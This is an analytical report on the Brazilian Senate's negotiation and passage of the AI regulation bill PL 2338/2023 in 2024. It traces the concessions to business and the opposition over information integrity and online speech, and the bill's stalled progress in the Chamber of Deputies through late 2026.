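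Contarato had proposed protections for workers in amendment no. 53, which Gomes accepted in part. The July text gave the SIA's council the new task of assessing, with the labour ministry, how AI affects the workforce, so that the government could limit the harm. Another provision aimed to curb mass dismissals and the extensive replacement of workers by AI, especially without collective bargaining.

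The IAB welcomed that provision but pointed out that the bill did not define a mass dismissal. The bill also used *demissão*, which technically means resignation by the employee. An employer could exploit such ambiguity in court against the workers the provision was supposed to protect.

Contarato said in June that he would not be unhappy if Gomes rejected some of his amendments, but he evidently kept asking for more. On 9 July Gomes joked that Contarato wanted to hold a constituent assembly inside the AI report, though he agreed that AI would eventually force Brazil to rethink labour relations.

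## How was agreement reached by December?

Gomes won over the opposition by deleting passages that it saw as a way to control online speech. He had already eased several of the bill's duties on businesses. Government senators accepted the deletions as part of a deal to pass the bill, which kept "information integrity" as one of its founding principles. Most of the visible progress toward agreement came between 28 November and 5 December.

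### A quiet autumn

The committee did little in public after the July recess. It held one hearing, and senators filed only four amendments before 28 November. Viana was away for much of that time, and when the committee met on 28 November, he mentioned an absence of almost five months.

The hearing, on 4 September, dealt with self-regulation and good practice. Senado Federal's log of the bill lists five speakers:

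- Courtney Lang of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group in Washington
- a lawyer for the CNI
- Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, also in Washington
- Ronaldo Lemos of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro
- Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer who also teaches

Nobody on the panel came from a trade union, a consumer group or an artists' association.

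Brasil de Fato reported that senators and ministries were negotiating a new version of the bill after the committee tried and failed to vote on it. The newspaper blamed that failure on technology companies, the CNI and resistance from the right.

### The text of 28 November

At the November meeting, Viana read out a long list of amendment numbers and declared Marcos Rogério's July requests for delay moot. Gomes counted 470 days since the committee began, four reports, five extensions and 149 amendments. He described the extensions as a response to everyone who had asked for more time.

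Much of Gomes's new supplementary opinion answered complaints from July. Izalci had objected that the bill regulated AI technology rather than its uses. According to Senado Federal's transcript, Gomes now said that the bill followed the principle of regulating use, "not the technology itself". He widened the exemptions for private use by individuals and for pre-market research and testing, except tests in real conditions. He also accepted an amendment from Izalci that removed large scale as a criterion for high risk. Gomes reasoned that most AI systems train on large volumes of data, so the criterion could have imposed heavy duties very widely.

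The biggest concession to business was probably on the preliminary assessment of a system's risk tier. Gomes changed it from a duty to a good practice, with incentives for companies that carried it out. High-risk systems would still have to meet the high-risk duties, but a company that skipped the assessment might never establish that its system was high-risk, and regulators would have less to check.

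These were the main changes between the July text and the one the Senate passed:

| Subject | 4 July | 10 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory | Voluntary good practice |
| Large scale as a criterion for high risk | Included | Dropped |
| Designated AI officer in companies | Included | Dropped |
| AI in internet applications | High-risk | Off the list |
| Information integrity | A principle, and a ground for adding high-risk uses | A principle only |
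| Rules on online content that may affect speech | No special limit on regulators | Only through specific legislation |
| Keeping the law current | Regulators could update the high-risk list | The SIA must also study periodically whether the law needs updating |

### Did the bill regulate speech?

The text touched on online speech in three places, apart from its list of principles. (The article numbers here are the ones Gomes used in December.)

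- **The high-risk list** covered AI that internet applications use to recommend or distribute content. A social network's feed could therefore bring its owner under the stricter duties.
- **Article 15** set the criteria for adding new high-risk uses. They included risks to information integrity, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism.
- **Article 31** linked generative AI to information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information.

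The opposition worried about how regulators might use such broad terms. On 9 July, Marcos Rogério said he had gone through the text line by line and found that AI was the smaller part of it. He thought the bill dealt with social networks as a whole and with disinformation, and that Brazil should follow the example of free, democratic countries. He kept his detailed objections for private talks with colleagues.

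Izalci, whose main concern was innovation, said that replacing "artificial intelligence" with "internet" would leave the bill much the same. Pontes said that a law on fake news should cover how AI affects fake news, and that the AI bill should deal only with how fake news affects AI.

On 4 July, Viana told the committee that it was creating only rules for AI and that all the other issues raised along the way had been removed, according to Senado Federal's transcript. He opened the discussion on 9 July by dismissing the talk of censorship on social media and promising that the report would contain "no kind of censorship".

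Rogério Carvalho, of the Workers' Party, defended the idea of integrity. According to the Federal Senate's transcript of 9 July, he said it meant seriousness and a commitment to society and to facts, including in scientific articles. He argued that AI had to have integrity because it would guide society.

Viana had a point that a risk classification is not a ban on opinions. But he was wrong that everything else had been removed, since Gomes deleted three more passages in December. Carvalho's definition also helps explain the opposition's fear, because a regulator deciding whether a recommendation system threatened information integrity would have to judge which information was reliable, and the opposition did not trust regulators to do that.

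On 28 November Gomes tried to settle the matter through the bill's wording. He said the high-risk classification would also take account of rights such as freedom of expression, and that information integrity could not be separated from "freedom of expression with responsibility". The opposition wanted the passages removed.

### Forty-seven amendments in a day

The committee planned to vote on 3 December. On 2 December senators filed 47 amendments, and Gomes eventually accepted 18 of them, at least in part:

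| Senator | Party | Filed | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mecias de Jesus | Republicanos | 19 | 5 |
| Efraim Filho | União Brasil | 8 | 4 |
| Izalci Lucas | Liberal Party | 7 | 3 |
| Marcos Rogério | Liberal Party | 6 | 4 |
| Carlos Portinho | Liberal Party | 2 | 2 |
| Humberto Costa | Workers' Party | 2 | 0 |
| Rogério Carvalho | Workers' Party | 2 | 0 |
| Carlos Viana | Podemos | 1 | 0 |

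The Liberal Party did best, with nine of its 15 amendments accepted, while the Workers' Party had none accepted in this round. Viana's amendment proposed free-trade zones for AI data centres, but Gomes rejected it because tax-free imports could hurt Brazilian equipment makers.

On 3 December, the day of the scheduled vote, Gomes filed a new opinion in which he ruled on dozens of new amendments. The committee postponed its meeting by 48 hours. The log does not include a reason, but members probably needed time to read the opinion. Laércio Oliveira filed another amendment that day.

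### What Gomes deleted

On 5 December Gomes read out the final version. He took AI in internet applications off the high-risk list, removed the speech and integrity criterion from article 15, and deleted article 31.

According to the Senado Federal's transcript, his reasons were that the entry on internet applications was "excessively generic" and that its imprecision could have unwanted effects on freedom of expression. He also said that the text could never be used to restrict that freedom, which is hard to reconcile with his first concern. If vague wording could affect speech, the opposition had reason to object to it, even if some of the talk of censorship online was exaggerated.

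Carvalho had tried to save a narrower rule with amendment no. 189, which would have classed AI as high-risk when services open to minors used it to distribute, prioritise or amplify content on a large scale. Gomes rejected the amendment because the bill already banned AI made to produce or spread child sexual abuse material. This was a weak reason, because the ban would not cover a feed that pushes self-harm videos to teenagers.

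The government's side kept information integrity as a founding principle, which can guide how courts and regulators read the rest of the law but imposes no specific duty on platforms. Gomes also rejected Marcos Rogério's amendment on a similar theme, which would have changed article 42 on reporting serious incidents.

### The last concession

The opinions of 3 and 5 December list nearly the same accepted amendments. The only addition in the later one is no. 157, by Marcos Rogério, which Gomes accepted in full.

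In *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* (2024), Rogério proposed that only specific legislation could regulate aspects of online content that may affect freedom of expression, including the use of AI to moderate and recommend content. He based the proposal on article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Brazil has adopted. He read the article as requiring any limit on speech to have a clear basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. He wanted to stop regulators from imposing such limits through their own rules.

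Even after the deletions, the SIA might have put recommendation systems back on the high-risk list under one of the remaining criteria, because Gomes had kept the list open. Amendment no. 157, which became article 77, made this much harder, since Congress would probably have to pass a separate law first.

The new article may also affect more than the high-risk list. A platform could cite it to challenge almost any SIA rule on how AI moderates or recommends content, even one meant to protect children.

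The two lists do not show when Gomes agreed to each deletion. He had partly accepted Marcos Rogério's amendment no. 153 by 3 December, and on 5 December he cited it for all the deletions. He may have agreed to some of them in the 48 hours between the two opinions, along with amendment no. 157.

### The votes on 5 and 10 December

The committee approved the bill by symbolic vote on 5 December (Congresso em Foco, *Comissão sobre inteligência artificial aprova regulamentação*, 2024). Senators use this method when they have a deal and do not need to record individual votes. Brasil de Fato attributed the result to an agreement between government and opposition over the passages on information integrity.

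Viana said he had spoken to the senators one by one, and that the report might not be everyone's favourite but was the one they could agree on. Gomes called the vote a first step and expected the bill to come back from the Chamber. That probably made it easier for both sides to accept a text they still hoped to change.

Despite the deletions, the government sought to speed up the bill. Randolfe Rodrigues, its leader in Congress, filed one of two requests for urgent treatment in the full Senate, and Carvalho filed the other. The Senate approved both requests that day but did not vote on the bill itself until 10 December.

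Esperidião Amin, who had said in July that he would believe the text when he saw it, evidently still had doubts. He filed 30 of the 45 floor amendments, then withdrew 14. The Liberal Party, the Workers' Party and Progressistas each requested a separate vote on one amendment. Those votes could have reopened the deal, but all three parties withdrew their requests.

The Senate passed the bill with four senators recorded against it, all on the right: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Marcos Rogério, Izalci and Pontes were not among the four.

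### Who gained, and who still objected?

Online platforms gained the most in December. Their recommendation systems came off the high-risk list, and article 77 made it harder to put them back quickly.

**Other businesses** had made most of their gains by 28 November. Gomes's final opinion accepted, at least in part, 21 of the 61 amendments he had rejected on 4 July. He credited at least seven of the 21 to Pontes. Ten of the 21 removed what Gomes now called excessive requirements for impact assessments, although in July he had defended public scrutiny of those assessments. He said he was correcting the record on most of the 21, because he had accepted them earlier without mentioning it.

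Gomes thanked the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp and the CNI, which he said had "indicated convergence" with the text. In July, by contrast, he had complained about the CNI's public attack. He still refused business requests to add employers' confederations to the SIA and to narrow the duties for general-purpose and generative AI. He said those duties already applied only to systems with systemic risk.

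Creators remained in a good position. Gomes accepted one copyright amendment in full and seven in part, and said the changes would avoid undue restrictions on authors' rights. He also especially thanked the artists who had campaigned for the bill.

Workers did worse, although Gomes kept part of Contarato's amendment no. 53, which now added training programmes to the guidelines on labour. He rejected three new amendments on workers' protection, including one from Costa and one from Carvalho, saying the text already offered "minimum guarantees". By his own account, these guarantees only guided public policy and left the government to develop the subject.

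Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) supported the 28 November text despite what the organisation called setbacks for workers' fundamental rights. The organisation thought the text balanced innovation with rights, but found the pressure from powerful industries extremely worrying. Its founder, Bruno Bioni, had helped draft the original proposal, so it had reason to want the bill to survive. The note is dated 3 December and refers to the 28 November text, so it does not show that the organisation approved of the final deletions.

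### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, and a special committee took it up that year with a programme of hearings. In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ruled out a vote that week. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). In late November *Deputado que relatou incentivos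 bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (Prado, 2026) still described Ribeiro as the rapporteur and quoted a campaigner who accused him of hollowing out the regulation. *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (Grandi, 2026) reported that on 2 December Motta announced a three-week push to finish pending votes before the recess on 23 December, with the 2027 budget as a main priority. The Chamber had apparently still not voted on the AI bill, almost two years after the Senate passed it.
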